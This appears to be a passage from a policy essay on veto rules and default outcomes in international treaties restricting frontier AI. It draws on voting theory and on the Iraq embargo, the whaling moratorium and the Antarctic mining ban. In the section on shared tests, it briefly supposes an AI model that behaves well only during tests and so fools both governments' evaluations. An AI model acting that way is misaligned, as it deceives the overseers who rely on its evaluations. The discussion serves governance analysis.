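MIRI's commentary on the coalition draft also describes major revisions as needing substantial support from the parties. Technical changes are meant to be quicker but still depend on the two powers.

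The choice of a Director-General could matter more than any amendment. Under the coalition draft, the two powers jointly appoint one for a four-year term, but the article creating the post does not provide for a stand-in if they can't agree on a successor. If the post were empty, the existing ban would continue, but nobody could propose new thresholds or make emergency changes. The council also adopts the budget by consensus, under an article with no rule for carrying over the previous year's funding. Either power could therefore weaken the agency considerably without violating any limit on training.

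### Prohibitions with a condition attached

Unlike MIRI's drafts, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is a short public appeal that sets up no institution. As Scher and colleagues recount, tens of thousands of people signed its call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead.

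A treaty based on it would have to settle who decides whether the conditions have been met. If the United States and China both had to agree, the ban would be a standing restriction, and either could prolong it by saying that scientists still disagreed. The conditions would still put some pressure on a government that refused to lift the ban, because it would have to argue that the science was unsettled instead of simply objecting. If an independent panel decided, neither government could prolong the ban this way. MIRI suggests similar conditions for ending the ban it proposes, such as a research field with years of success in making AI systems safe, but leaves the details open.

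*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Unless it reached that conclusion, development would continue under supervision.

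A veto over the key finding would have opposite effects in the two proposals. If the Statement became a treaty, one government could keep the ban in place by refusing to accept that superintelligence was safe. In the network proposal, one government could let development continue by stopping the institutes from finding that the risks were unacceptable. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on whether the network let any one institute order a pause, which would leave the decision to the strictest, or required unanimity, which would leave it to the most lenient. China would also need a place in the network, since the institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list as already established include an American one but no Chinese one.

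The burden of proof also acts as a default. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because Righetti's approach would let the developer continue and Miotti and Wasil's would make it stop. The UK's institute warned in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe, so inconclusive results would be common.

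Several older proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review include restrictive defaults:

- Miotti and Wasil's treaty sets a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of MIRI's ceiling, and has governments review it at least once a year in Geneva. A review is not an expiry date, so unless the treaty provided otherwise, a meeting that ended in disagreement would leave the threshold in place.
- Tolga Bilge's treaty reserves training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and bans it altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵. If governments could not agree on what the laboratory should build, no private company could lawfully build it instead.
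- Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit development that poses an unacceptable risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist, which again raises the question of who decides that they do.

Domestic laws have usually avoided deadlock by giving one office the power to revise a threshold. The European Union's AI Act gives this power to the EU AI Office, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave it to the US Secretary of Commerce. No rival government can veto such an office's decision, though the office can still delay or decide badly.

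### Proposals from 2026

Much of the work published in 2026 is more about how to verify an agreement than how its members would vote. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including MIRI's coalition draft. Four would have an authority approve training runs in advance, and six include challenge inspections. The paper sets institutional design aside, so it does not cover who could block an approval or an inspection. MIRI's two drafts suggest that who can block an inspection can matter as much as the measures themselves, since the drafts contain nearly identical inspection powers but one subjects them to a majority vote and the other lets the inspected country veto their use.

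*The Closing Window* (2026) uses MIRI's coalition draft as the model for a regime of compute limits, chip monitoring and research restrictions. Its main concern is whether governments can still impose such a regime if they later decide that AI development is too dangerous. Preserving that option leaves the permissive default in place, so one alarmed power would still need the other's consent to create a limit.

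*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts ordinary enforcement, through sanctions or the Security Council, with a system in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. The computers would run only while every key holder cooperated, so any signatory could halt development by withholding its key, without needing to win a vote.

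## Which mistakes each default makes more likely

The two states in the earlier examples disagreed because they wanted different rules. Governments that all want to allow safe AI systems and stop dangerous ones could still disagree because one of them has misread the evidence. Tests cannot show for certain whether a system is safe, so each government will sometimes be wrong. The default decides what happens when their judgements differ, and it makes one of two mistakes, allowing a dangerous system or stopping a safe one, more common and the other rarer.

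### Two fallible judges

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of screening projects when the people judging them make errors. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two offices approve it in turn. In a polyarchy, such as a market with two firms, a project that one firm rejects can still go ahead if the other accepts it.

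If two judges each independently approve a project with probability *q*, both approve it with probability *q*² and at least one does with probability *q*(2 − *q*). The difference, 2*q*(1 − *q*), is the chance that they disagree. Requiring both approvals rather than just one therefore lets fewer bad projects through but also rejects more good ones, however one defines good and bad.

Under a restrictive default, an AI agency with two veto holders works like the hierarchy, because a developer needs both governments' approval to release a system. Under a permissive default, either government's approval is enough, because both must agree to block the system. Suppose each government misjudges 20% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

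| Rule | Dangerous systems that get through | Safe systems that don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrictive default** (both must approve) | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% |
| **Permissive default** (both must agree to block) | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| **One government decides alone** | 20% | 20% |

A second government with a veto changes the mix of mistakes, but the two error rates still add up to 40%. Three equally reliable governments voting by majority would make each mistake only about 10% of the time, but powers that insist on a veto would not accept majority voting. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies how much agreement a committee should require given the trade-off between the two mistakes.

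The wording of a rule matters less than whose refusal can block a project. As Sah and Stiglitz point out, letting a project go ahead unless either judge vetoes it gives the same results as requiring both to approve it. An agency could describe its rule as a right to object and still have the restrictive default's error rates of 4% and 36%, provided that neither government misses the deadline for objecting.

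### The break-even point

The two defaults give different results only when one government considers a system safe and the other considers it dangerous. With 20% error rates, this happens for 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of dangerous systems and 32% of safe ones. The restrictive default stops all of these systems, and the permissive default lets them all through.

Let *p* be the chance that a system is dangerous before either government has examined it, *L* the harm from releasing a dangerous system, and *C* the cost of blocking a safe one. For each system that comes before the agency, the restrictive default prevents an expected harm of 0.32*pL* and adds an expected cost of 0.32(1 − *p*)*C*. The 0.32 cancels, so the restrictive default is better when

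*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Sah and Stiglitz reach the same kind of result by asking whether projects with "mixed reviews" are worth undertaking on average. If releasing a dangerous system does ten times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the restrictive default is better when more than one system in 11 is dangerous. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold is one in 101.

When two equally reliable governments disagree, their judgments cancel out, and the agency keeps its original estimate of the danger, whatever their error rate. The error rate does affect how much the default matters, because governments that were wrong 1% of the time would disagree about only 2% of systems.

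The condition changes if one kind of error is more common. Suppose each government misses 40% of dangerous systems but raises a false alarm about only 10% of safe ones, which could happen if the worst dangers are hard to find. The governments would then split over 48% of dangerous systems and 18% of safe ones. A split would make it more likely that the system was dangerous, and the restrictive default would be better whenever *pL* exceeded 0.375(1 − *p*)*C*.

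*L* and *C* also depend on which mistakes people can correct. If a developer can reapply after a year, *C* is the value of one year's use of the system, but if a refusal is permanent, *C* includes the value of all its future use. *L* is smaller if a company can shut a dangerous system down than if copies have already spread. An agency could therefore reasonably use different defaults for different decisions.

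### Shared tests and biased votes

The calculation assumes that the governments make their mistakes independently. But they might rely on the same tests, and a model that behaved well only during tests could then fool both. If they shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, 12% of dangerous systems would get through under the restrictive default, three times as many as before, and the agency would block 28% of safe ones. If they always shared a judgement, both figures would be 20% under either default. The second veto therefore adds protection against dangerous systems only if the second government runs some of its own tests.

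Governments may also vote out of rivalry instead of following the evidence. A government might approve whatever its own companies build and object to whatever its rival's companies build, either to hold those companies back or to extract a concession on something else. The next table covers a system from a company in State A, with governments that are wrong 20% of the time when they follow the evidence. In each pair of figures, the first is the share of dangerous systems that are allowed and the second is the share of safe systems that are blocked.

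| How the governments vote | Restrictive default | Permissive default | Restrictive default is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both follow the evidence** | 4%, 36% | 36%, 4% | *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C* |
| **A always approves, B follows the evidence** | 20%, 20% | 100%, 0% | 4*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C* |
| **A follows the evidence, B always objects** | 0%, 100% | 20%, 20% | *pL* > 4(1 − *p*)*C* |
| **A always approves, B always objects** | 0%, 100% | 100%, 0% | *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C* |

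The case for a restrictive default is stronger if A favours its own companies, because B's judgement then matters only if B can block a system alone. The case is weaker if B objects to everything, because A's judgement then matters only if A can release a system alone. If both are biased, the default decides every case regardless of the evidence.

It is hard to say which bias would be more common. American officials want American laboratories to keep their lead over China, which gives these officials a reason both to approve American systems and to obstruct Chinese ones.

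### Governments that know the rule

A government that understands the voting rule may vote against its own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer examined juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore vote to convict, reasoning that if their vote matters, the others must have seen strong evidence of guilt. They showed that unanimity can then produce many mistakes of both kinds, convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that a larger jury can be more likely than a smaller one to convict an innocent person.

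The same reasoning applies to a restrictive default. Suppose 5% of systems are dangerous and releasing one does ten times as much harm as blocking a safe one. State B's tests suggest that a system is dangerous. B's veto matters only if A has approved the system, presumably because A's tests found it safe. The two results cancel out, leaving a 5% chance of danger, so B would rather approve.

B can't always reason this way, though. If both governments approved everything, B would learn nothing from A's approval and should rely on its own tests again. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each approves about a quarter of the systems that its own tests flag as dangerous. The agency then lets through about 16% of dangerous systems instead of 4%, and blocks 28% of safe ones instead of 36%.

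This happens because the restrictive default is wrong for those stakes. If 20% of systems were dangerous, *pL* would exceed (1 − *p*)*C*, and neither government would have reason to ignore its own warning. Strategic voting therefore partly corrects for a badly chosen default, at least between governments that share a goal.

Sah and Stiglitz found that when judges can choose how strict to be, firms in a polyarchy set a higher standard than offices in a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck what they accept and the other firm may already have rejected it. A government whose approval alone could release a system might also demand better evidence, so the real difference between the defaults could be smaller than the gap between 4% and 36%.

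Real juries also talk and sometimes fail to reach a verdict. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds limited communication and mistrials to models of this kind, and identifies conditions under which jurors do best by voting on their own evidence. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. Governments could share test results too, and a developer could apply again after a deadlock. But governments might not want to show a rival what their most capable systems can do.

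### The unilateralist's curse

Under a permissive default, more dangerous systems get through as the number of actors who can go ahead grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the action would do good overall, but each may misjudge it. If the action is harmful and each of *N* members has an independent chance *e* of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

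1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ.

If each actor independently has a 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 36% for two actors, 67% for five and 89% for ten. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier, and presumably some had decided against it. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

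Without a treaty, the relevant number for AI is how many developers could build a dangerous system and have governments that would let them. Even under an agreement, each government might still judge for itself. Rodriguez and Cox describe "Plan A", a proposed deal between the United States and China to slow AI development, under which each country would regulate its own companies while others verified what they did. A company in one country might still get permission to build a dangerous design that the other country had rejected, unless the deal also set common standards.

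The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the Security Council as an example, though they accept that some vetoes there reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good. If five governments, each with a 20% error rate, all had to approve AI systems, they would block 67% of safe ones. A ban that all five had to agree to lift would have the same problem.

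Members of such a group can partly correct for the curse by asking what it would mean if their own vote were decisive, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors do. In one version of the model, where the typical estimation error is 1, each of two actors who can go ahead alone should do so only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. Likewise, a veto holder considering blocking a system should become less confident in its objection when everyone else has approved the system. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest majority voting, which comes close to the best possible result in their model.

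They themselves raise the serious objection that many advances came from people who defied the majority, so a rule against acting alone might have made history worse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasizes this admission. Part of the reply is that people may remember the mavericks who were right more readily than the ones who did damage. Also, nobody could look back on an action that had killed everyone, so history provides little evidence about risks of that size.

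### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A restrictive default has a further advantage if a release is irreversible and governments can learn something by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this argument for the use of natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, but it can't restore the valley after building if the valley proves more valuable than expected.

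In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) restates the argument as a choice over two periods. The option value is the expected result of choosing after the facts are known, minus the expected result of the choice that looks best on average today. It is never negative, because a government that learns nothing new can still do what it would have done today.

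Suppose a safe AI system would provide benefits worth 10 a year for two years, a dangerous one would do irreversible harm worth 100, and 10% of systems are dangerous. Releasing the system now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. If a year of research would show for certain whether the system is dangerous, waiting has a higher expected value, 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the government loses a year of benefits if the system is safe but avoids the harm if it is dangerous.

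Waiting loses its advantage if the research is less likely to succeed. With only a 50% chance of finding the answer, waiting is worth 4.5, and the government should release the system now. OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that, in general, delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty.

A veto can also destroy the option value of waiting. Waiting is worth 9 only if the agency permits the system once research shows it is safe. If there is more than a one in nine chance that a veto holder will still refuse, waiting is worth less than 8, and immediate release is better. In the first example, safe systems failed to get both approvals 36% of the time. Option value is therefore a good argument for a temporary restriction, but a weaker one if a single government can prolong the restriction.

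Several recent arguments for slowing AI development depend on what people would do with the extra time. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses the group's estimates to model a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and more capable AI.

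In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. Doing safety research first reduces it to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures assume that safety research is just productive enough for the company to keep the monthly risk below a cap without delaying any advance by more than a year. If research is much less productive, no policy can do both. Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity, and the 75% is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, so the model is better evidence of what matters than of how large the risk is.

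In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord says a common mistake about AI is to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. This is a fair criticism of a permissive default that nobody chose. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify a restriction either. The restriction has to prevent enough harm, or produce enough knowledge, to outweigh its disadvantages.

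### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that the harm from delay could be enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, launching immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

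The choice is less extreme when safety can improve with time. In most of the cases that Bostrom models, the best delay is between zero and a few years. It is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and achieves too little if progress is very slow.

About 62 million people, or 0.8% of those now alive, would die during a year's delay. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, the delay would, by a rough count, save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. That reduction should be easy to achieve if safety research is going well, but each further year of a ban would have to reduce the risk by that much again.

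Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much longer delays to avoid extinction, as Bostrom showed in earlier work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's new paper as a case for accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent. The description is only partly fair, because under many assumptions the paper recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

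Bostrom lists a temporary moratorium that becomes a "de facto permaban" among the ways a pause could go wrong. A veto over lifting restrictions makes this more likely. Even if the best delay were three years, a restriction would last until the more cautious government agreed to lift it, and that government might be mistaken or want something in return. A permissive default carries the opposite risk, since the less cautious government could block even a three-year pause.

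A restriction can also outlast the beliefs behind it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends limits that tighten or loosen as the regulator learns more. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a technology that nobody can take back once it has spread. They show that when the regulator doesn't know what a company knows or wants, the best guaranteed result comes from capping how fast the company can scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. But their regulator is a single decision-maker. Two veto holders can adjust a cap inside the gridlock range only if both accept the new evidence.

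Koh and Sanguanmoo also distinguish learning by waiting, in which facts about a technology emerge with time and research, from learning by doing, in which they emerge only when people use it on a larger scale. If people could learn that large models are safe only by training and studying them, a strict compute ceiling would prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to raise it. But training those models would mean taking the risk the ceiling was meant to avoid. Exceptions for closely supervised experiments might help, if both governments would approve them.

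Finally, a restriction can benefit those who already have what it prohibits. A company with a large model would face less competition if a ceiling stopped others from training an equal one and the treaty let it keep selling its own. It would have to persuade only one veto holder to keep the ceiling in place. Bostrom describes a more dangerous version, in which a pause exempts national security. AI development could then move into military programmes with less public oversight, which would make it easier for a small group to seize or concentrate power. A government with such an exemption would have good reason to keep the ban on everyone else, and could use its veto to do so.

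## Restrictions that stand until the veto holders agree to lift them

The best-known reverse veto kept the UN embargo on Iraq in force until 2003. The United States and Britain could prolong the embargo by refusing to end it, while Iraq, which bore most of the burden, had no vote. Bans on commercial whaling and Antarctic mining have lasted longer, under different rules for lifting them. Many governments came to oppose the embargo and the whaling ban, but hardly any have challenged the mining ban.

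### The embargo on Iraq

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq except in medicine and some food. The embargo had no end date. After the war, *Resolution 687 (1991)* set out how it could end. Other countries could buy Iraqi oil again once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council would also review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every 60 days, in light of the government's "policies and practices".

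Lifting either ban required a Council vote that any permanent member could veto, so the ban stayed in place if a review ended in disagreement. Six days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 689 (1991)* explicitly applied the same rule to a team of observers on the Iraq–Kuwait border, whose mission could be "terminated only by a further decision of the Council".

In a 1993 article on the legitimacy of the UN Security Council, David Caron, an American professor of international law, called the power to block a decision to end a Council measure a "reverse veto". He concluded that Council measures do not lapse on their own, so one permanent member can keep a measure in force after most of the Council has turned against it. He proposed that a resolution set its own voting rule for ending it, requiring a large majority but not the consent of every permanent member. Galbraith (2015) notes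 in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that this would shift power to the Council's elected members.

If ten of the Council's 15 votes had been enough to end the embargo on Iraq, the United States and Britain would have needed the support of four other members to keep it. Caron's remedy would not help an AI agency with a council of two, because any majority of two members includes both.

In 1991, Britain and the United States insisted that only the Council could lift the sanctions on Iraq. But in December 1979, Britain had told the Council that governments no longer had to apply the sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, because the rebel colony had returned to British rule. African governments and the Soviet Union objected that Britain could not decide this alone. The Council called for an end to the sanctions nine days later, so nobody had to settle the argument. A restrictive default is weaker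 if a powerful government can declare that it has lapsed.

According to Graham-Brown (1995), in *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions*, Iraq pressed for a complete end to the embargo from late 1993. France and Russia encouraged it, and China was generally supportive. France and Russia were already discussing terms for exploring Iraqi oil fields, and Iraq owed Russia large debts. France, Russia and China argued that Iraq had nearly met the conditions on weapons, so the ban on buying its oil should soon end. The United States and Britain replied that Iraq first had to comply with every relevant resolution, including one on its treatment of its own population.

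The wording was vague enough for each permanent member to decide what Iraq still had to do. The chief weapons inspector, Rolf Ekeus, reported that monitoring was in place but questioned whether Iraq had told the truth about its past programmes. Both those who wanted to lift the sanctions and those who wanted to keep them cited his findings. American officials doubted that the Iraqi government could stay in power if it stopped repressing its people. Graham-Brown writes that they made it clear they wanted to keep the sanctions even if that meant "moving the goalposts".

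This gave Iraq less reason to comply, because compliance might not have brought any relief. But the distrust had a basis, since Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had hidden a biological weapons programme from the inspectors.

### Oil-for-food and the end of the embargo

By the mid-1990s, even the United States and Britain preferred some relief to a full embargo. The embargo was stricter than any permanent member wanted, so it lay outside the spatial model's gridlock range and the Council could loosen it. In April 1995, the Council offered to let Iraq sell a limited amount of oil and spend most of the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods under UN supervision.

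Oil sales under the oil-for-food programme began in December 1996. The Council had meant the programme to be temporary, but Oette (1999) observed in *Die Entwicklung des Oil for Food-Programms und die gegenwärtige humanitäre Lage* that nearly three years later it had no end in sight. The Council kept extending it for 180 days at a time. In 1998, the Council raised the limit on sales from $2 billion to $5.256 billion per period, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*.

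The programme made the embargo more bearable, and therefore easier to prolong. Unlike the embargo, it lapsed by default, and the full embargo would have returned if the Council had failed to renew it. So the United States could have ended the relief alone by vetoing a renewal, while France and Russia together could not end the embargo.

Many purchases also needed approval from a committee, where any Council member could put a contract on hold. By 2002, members had held up contracts worth about $5 billion, most at the request of the United States. In May of that year, the Council stopped requiring the committee's approval for civilian goods not on a list of items with possible military uses. This change left the embargo in place but reduced the number of decisions that one government could block.

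The death toll is still disputed. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one estimate that the 1991 war and the sanctions caused between 380,000 and 480,000 deaths among children under five by 1998. Another estimate puts excess deaths up to 1996 at no more than 68,000. The high estimate drew on a 1999 survey that the Iraqi government helped carry out. In 2017, the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the government had manipulated the survey, because later surveys showed no comparable rise in child deaths. The highest figures are therefore probably wrong.

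Even so, the hardship was real. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an analysis by Iraq's health ministry suggesting that health care funding fell by 90% during the 1990s. The paper also lists wars and economic mismanagement as causes of the country's decline.

The embargo damaged the Council's standing long before anyone could settle the numbers. A 1999 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *End U.N. Sanctions Against Iraq*, described a "sanctions fatigue" that had nearly destroyed the Council's consensus. Several senior UN officials in Iraq resigned in protest, including Jutta Burghardt, who ran the World Food Programme's operations there. In *The humanitarian situation in Iraq, the humanitarian program 'Oil for Food'*, Burghardt recounts that she left in March 2000, after the Council had passed a new resolution on the embargo with France, Russia and China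 abstaining.

That resolution offered to suspend the civilian sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with new inspectors. Iraq rejected the offer, which would have given it little security even if it cooperated, because a single veto could have stopped any renewal of the suspension and brought the sanctions back.

Iraq also found ways around the embargo. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reported in 2005 that the Iraqi government had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks under oil-for-food. The government earned roughly $11 billion more by smuggling oil, much of it to Jordan and Turkey. The United States, though strict about contracts, largely tolerated this trade because both countries were its allies.

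The embargo ended after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 and overthrew its government. They then proposed an immediate end to the sanctions, as Fourth Freedom Forum's *end game removing sanctions in iraq* describes. Russia, which had wanted the embargo lifted for years, at first argued that inspectors should certify Iraq's disarmament before the Council acted. It gave way, and on 22 May, almost 13 years after the sanctions began, the Council lifted all of them except the arms embargo. The sanctions ended because the governments that had prolonged them no longer wanted them, although nobody had established that Iraq met the original conditions.

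The reverse veto protected the embargo, and Galbraith points out that it also kept the resolutions on the first Gulf War in force. The United States later cited those resolutions as legal grounds for the second war.

*A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette 2002) describes how the Council moved away from sanctions with no time limit after its experience with Iraq. The Council set end dates for several new measures, including a one-year limit on sanctions against Liberia in 2001.

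Like an end date, a condition for ending a measure can remove a reverse veto. In 1995, the Council decided that its arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia would end in stages after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed a peace agreement. Galbraith calls such a clause a "trigger termination", because someone other than the Council can trigger the measure's end. It works well when the condition is easy to check, such as whether an agreement has been signed, and less well when it is hard to check, such as whether superintelligence is safe.

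Galbraith notes that governments can also be reluctant to adopt a measure that is hard to end. In recent years, China, Russia and the Council's African members have opposed almost all new sanctions, though International Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* attributes this mainly to worsening relations between the powers.

### The whaling moratorium

No state has a veto in the International Whaling Commission, but a minority of members can keep its restrictions in force. In 1982, the Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised a scientific assessment by 1990, after which it would consider other limits, but it set no end date, so the limits stayed at zero.

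A change needs the support of three quarters of the members that vote for or against it. If all 89 current members voted, 67 would have to support resuming whaling, and 23 could block it. In the spatial model, the decisive government would be the 23rd strictest, however strongly the 66 less strict governments wanted change.

The whaling countries have sometimes had a bare majority. In 2006, the Commission passed a declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because changing the catch limits required three quarters of the vote. In 2018, Japan proposed allowing catches from abundant stocks and making the Commission's rules easier to change, but lost 41 to 27. Japan left the Commission the following year.

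Scientific advice did not end the moratorium either. The Commission's scientists developed a cautious method for calculating sustainable catches, and in 1993 the chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned because the Commission would not adopt it. The Commission accepted the method a year later but has never used it to set commercial catch limits. Some members wanted stronger inspection first, and others objected to killing whales at all. The moratorium began partly as a response to scientific uncertainty, but many governments had other reasons to keep it once that uncertainty shrank. An AI ban could outlast its original justification in the same way, for instance if a government came to value it for protecting jobs.

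The whaling convention lets a government exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within 90 days. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling adopted in 1982. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, Japan because the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, under quotas it sets itself. Iceland had not objected in time, but it left the Commission in 1992, returned in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt commercially, according to Kämmerer's *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)* (2026).

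A similar right to object would make a compute ceiling almost meaningless, since the United States or China could exempt itself without winning a vote. But the right to object may also have made the moratorium possible, because governments that could opt out had less reason to fight the vote or leave the Commission.

Governments could also get around the ban by issuing their own permits to kill whales for research. From 1987, Japan used such permits to take hundreds of whales a year, and the meat was sold. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research under the convention. Japan ended that programme but began another in the same waters the next year. If an AI agency let each government approve its own exceptions for medical research, governments might well use them to get around its restrictions in the same way.

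*IWC70 Hobart 2026* (Jennifer D., 2026) reports that hunters have killed more than 45,000 whales since 1986. That is fewer than were killed in a single year in the early 1960s, although catches had already fallen substantially before the moratorium.

The Commission also allows some indigenous communities to hunt whales for food. These permissions used to expire unless three quarters of the voting members renewed them, which gave the whaling countries something to bargain with. In 2002, Japan and its allies blocked the renewal for bowhead whales hunted by indigenous people in Alaska and Russia, and gave way only at a special meeting five months later. In 2018, the Commission agreed that from 2026 existing limits could continue automatically if scientists found that they would not harm the whales and the hunts stayed the same. Changing this default removed this source of leverage without changing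 the moratorium.

Some whale populations have recovered strongly. About 50,000 humpbacks were migrating to Antarctic feeding grounds this year, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). But the moratorium explains only part of this recovery, because the Commission had already banned humpback hunting in the Southern Hemisphere in 1963. Blue whales received protection there a few years later, but by the late 1990s their numbers around Antarctica were still only about 1% of the original level.

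The moratorium mattered more for species that whalers were still hunting in 1982, above all minke whales. The Commission estimated that there were about 515,000 Antarctic minkes in the 1990s and early 2000s. A small, well-policed catch would probably not have endangered them, which supports the whaling countries' case. But it is doubtful that the catch would have been well policed, since Soviet fleets killed around 180,000 whales between 1948 and 1973 without reporting them to the Commission. A complete ban is easier to enforce than a quota, because any commercial catch is evidence of a violation.

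The economic cost of the moratorium has probably been small, since demand for whale meat in Japan had collapsed well before it began. The moratorium has done more harm to the Commission, which has spent decades on a dispute that neither side can win.

The Commission again left the moratorium in place at its latest meeting, in Hobart, Australia. Antigua and Barbuda, supported by Palau, Togo and two other Caribbean states, proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew the resolution on the final day, 2 October, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026).

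The same meeting rejected a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which governments have sought since the 1990s. A majority was again not enough, as Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reported. The sanctuary would have made little difference while the moratorium lasts, but it would have given whales there a second protection that also took a three-quarters vote to remove. The voting rule that protects the moratorium therefore also prevents its supporters from reinforcing it.

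### The ban on mining in Antarctica

The mining ban replaced an agreement that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. The countries that govern Antarctica under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty concluded that agreement in 1988. It could not take effect without Australia and France, which refused to ratify it the next year. In 1991, the treaty's members signed a protocol in Madrid that prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The protocol came into force in January 1998.

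The ban on Antarctic mining has no end date, despite frequent reports that it expires in 2048. Until that year, changing it requires the agreement of all the Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties, the countries with a vote on Antarctic affairs. There are now 29 of them, including the United States, China and Russia, and any one can keep the ban in place.

From January 2048, 50 years after the protocol came into force, any consultative party can call a conference to review it. The rules for changing it then become easier in one respect:

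- **Adopting a change** takes a majority of all the parties, including three quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. At least 20 of those states must agree, so seven can block it.
- **Bringing the change into force** takes ratification by three quarters of the consultative parties, including every one of the original 26. A single one of them can still block it.
- **Lifting the mining ban** also requires a binding set of rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

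If ratification stalls and a change to the mining ban has not come into force within three years of its adoption, any party can give notice and leave the protocol two years later. Even if a conference adopted a change in 2048, no state could leave by this route before 2053.

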